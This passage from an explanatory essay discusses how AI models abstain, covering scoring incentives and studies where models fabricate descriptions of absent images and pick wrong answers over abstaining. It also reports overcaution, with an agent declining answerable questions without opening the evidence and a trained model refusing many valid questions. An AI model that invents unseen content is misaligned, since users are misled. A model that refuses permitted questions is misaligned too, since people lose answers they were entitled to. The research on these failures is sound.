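Let $u$ be the chance that the question lacks information, and $q$ the chance that the model solves it if it doesn't. Under this scoring, abstaining earns $2u-1$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)q$. The model can also earn the same points for following the required format and acting on its own verdict whether it abstains or answers. Ignoring a small adjustment for length, abstaining therefore scores higher when $u>(1+q)/(2+q)$, a threshold between a half and two thirds. If the question clearly contains enough information but is too hard for the model, a wrong answer still scores higher than "I don't know". The training therefore teaches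 a model to report that a question is incomplete, but discourages it from saying that it can't solve a complete one.

### Abstaining at the right time

A model can also abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining became the only correct choice. Every model answered both versions three times.

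| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Right answers when present (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 56% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures that Wilcox and colleagues report. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by an average of only 5.05 percentage points across all eight models.

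We should partly expect a small rise, because the models had to answer questions about individual papers' findings from memory, and a model that hasn't learned a finding can't detect that the right option is missing. But this can't fully explain the result. Sol chose the right answer 58% of the time when it was available. Random guessing among four answers would give 25%, so Sol must have had some basis for choosing on roughly 43% of the questions. When the right answer was removed, it abstained on only 2.1% of the questions and chose a wrong answer on the rest.

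Astra was much more cautious. When the right answer was present, about 92% of the answers it gave were correct. Sol would rank above Astra on an exam without penalties, but below it on one with a penalty of 3. These results also depend on the quality of the questions, which language models wrote and checked without review by Arctic scientists.

*EarthRecord* (2026) found that models abstained better when they could examine the evidence themselves. It tested models as agents that look up satellite images and maps to answer questions about four decades of land change. For 12 questions, the available evidence is insufficient. Each model attempted each of these questions three times. Ten models correctly reported that the evidence was insufficient in at least 30 of their 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in five.

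Some of the cautious models abstained too often. GPT-6 Astra also reported insufficient evidence in 38.8% of runs on recognition questions that did have an answer, usually after only two or three steps and mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. A good test of abstention should therefore record whether an agent that can look for more evidence did so before declining.

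### Pictures that nobody supplied

A picture that fails to upload is a missing value, because the user has a picture in mind and the question has an answer. The model should say that the picture is absent. *MIRAGE* tested whether models do this by asking them 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without an image. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described an image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time.

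The invented images were skewed towards disease. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, it reported diseases more often than normal results. Melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common diagnoses. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this is because people collect images that show something noteworthy, which in imputation terms means that the model fills the gap from a biased sample.

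Their training method resembles Zolkepli's. They showed each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The question stays the same, so the model can learn when to decline only from the image. To find out which examples mattered, they trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations:

| Training examples | Unsupported answers, black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Declined with the right image |
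|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on ordinary questions with the right images made the problem much worse. Adding black images to the training stopped the model from describing black images but made almost no difference when the image was the wrong one. If speech recognisers learn in the same way, training them on room tone may not stop them from inventing text for music or traffic.

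The last row also shows a drawback of the training, as the fully trained model refused more than a fifth of the questions that came with the right image. This refusal rate varied widely between otherwise identical training runs, from 3.5% to 25.0% for this model on the final test. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, unsupported answers fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

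Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one run, this reduced refusals of valid questions from 29.2% to 10.0%, with unsupported answers at 10.3%. The adjustment works much like the threshold $t$, so a hospital could set its model to decline more readily than a photo-captioning service would.
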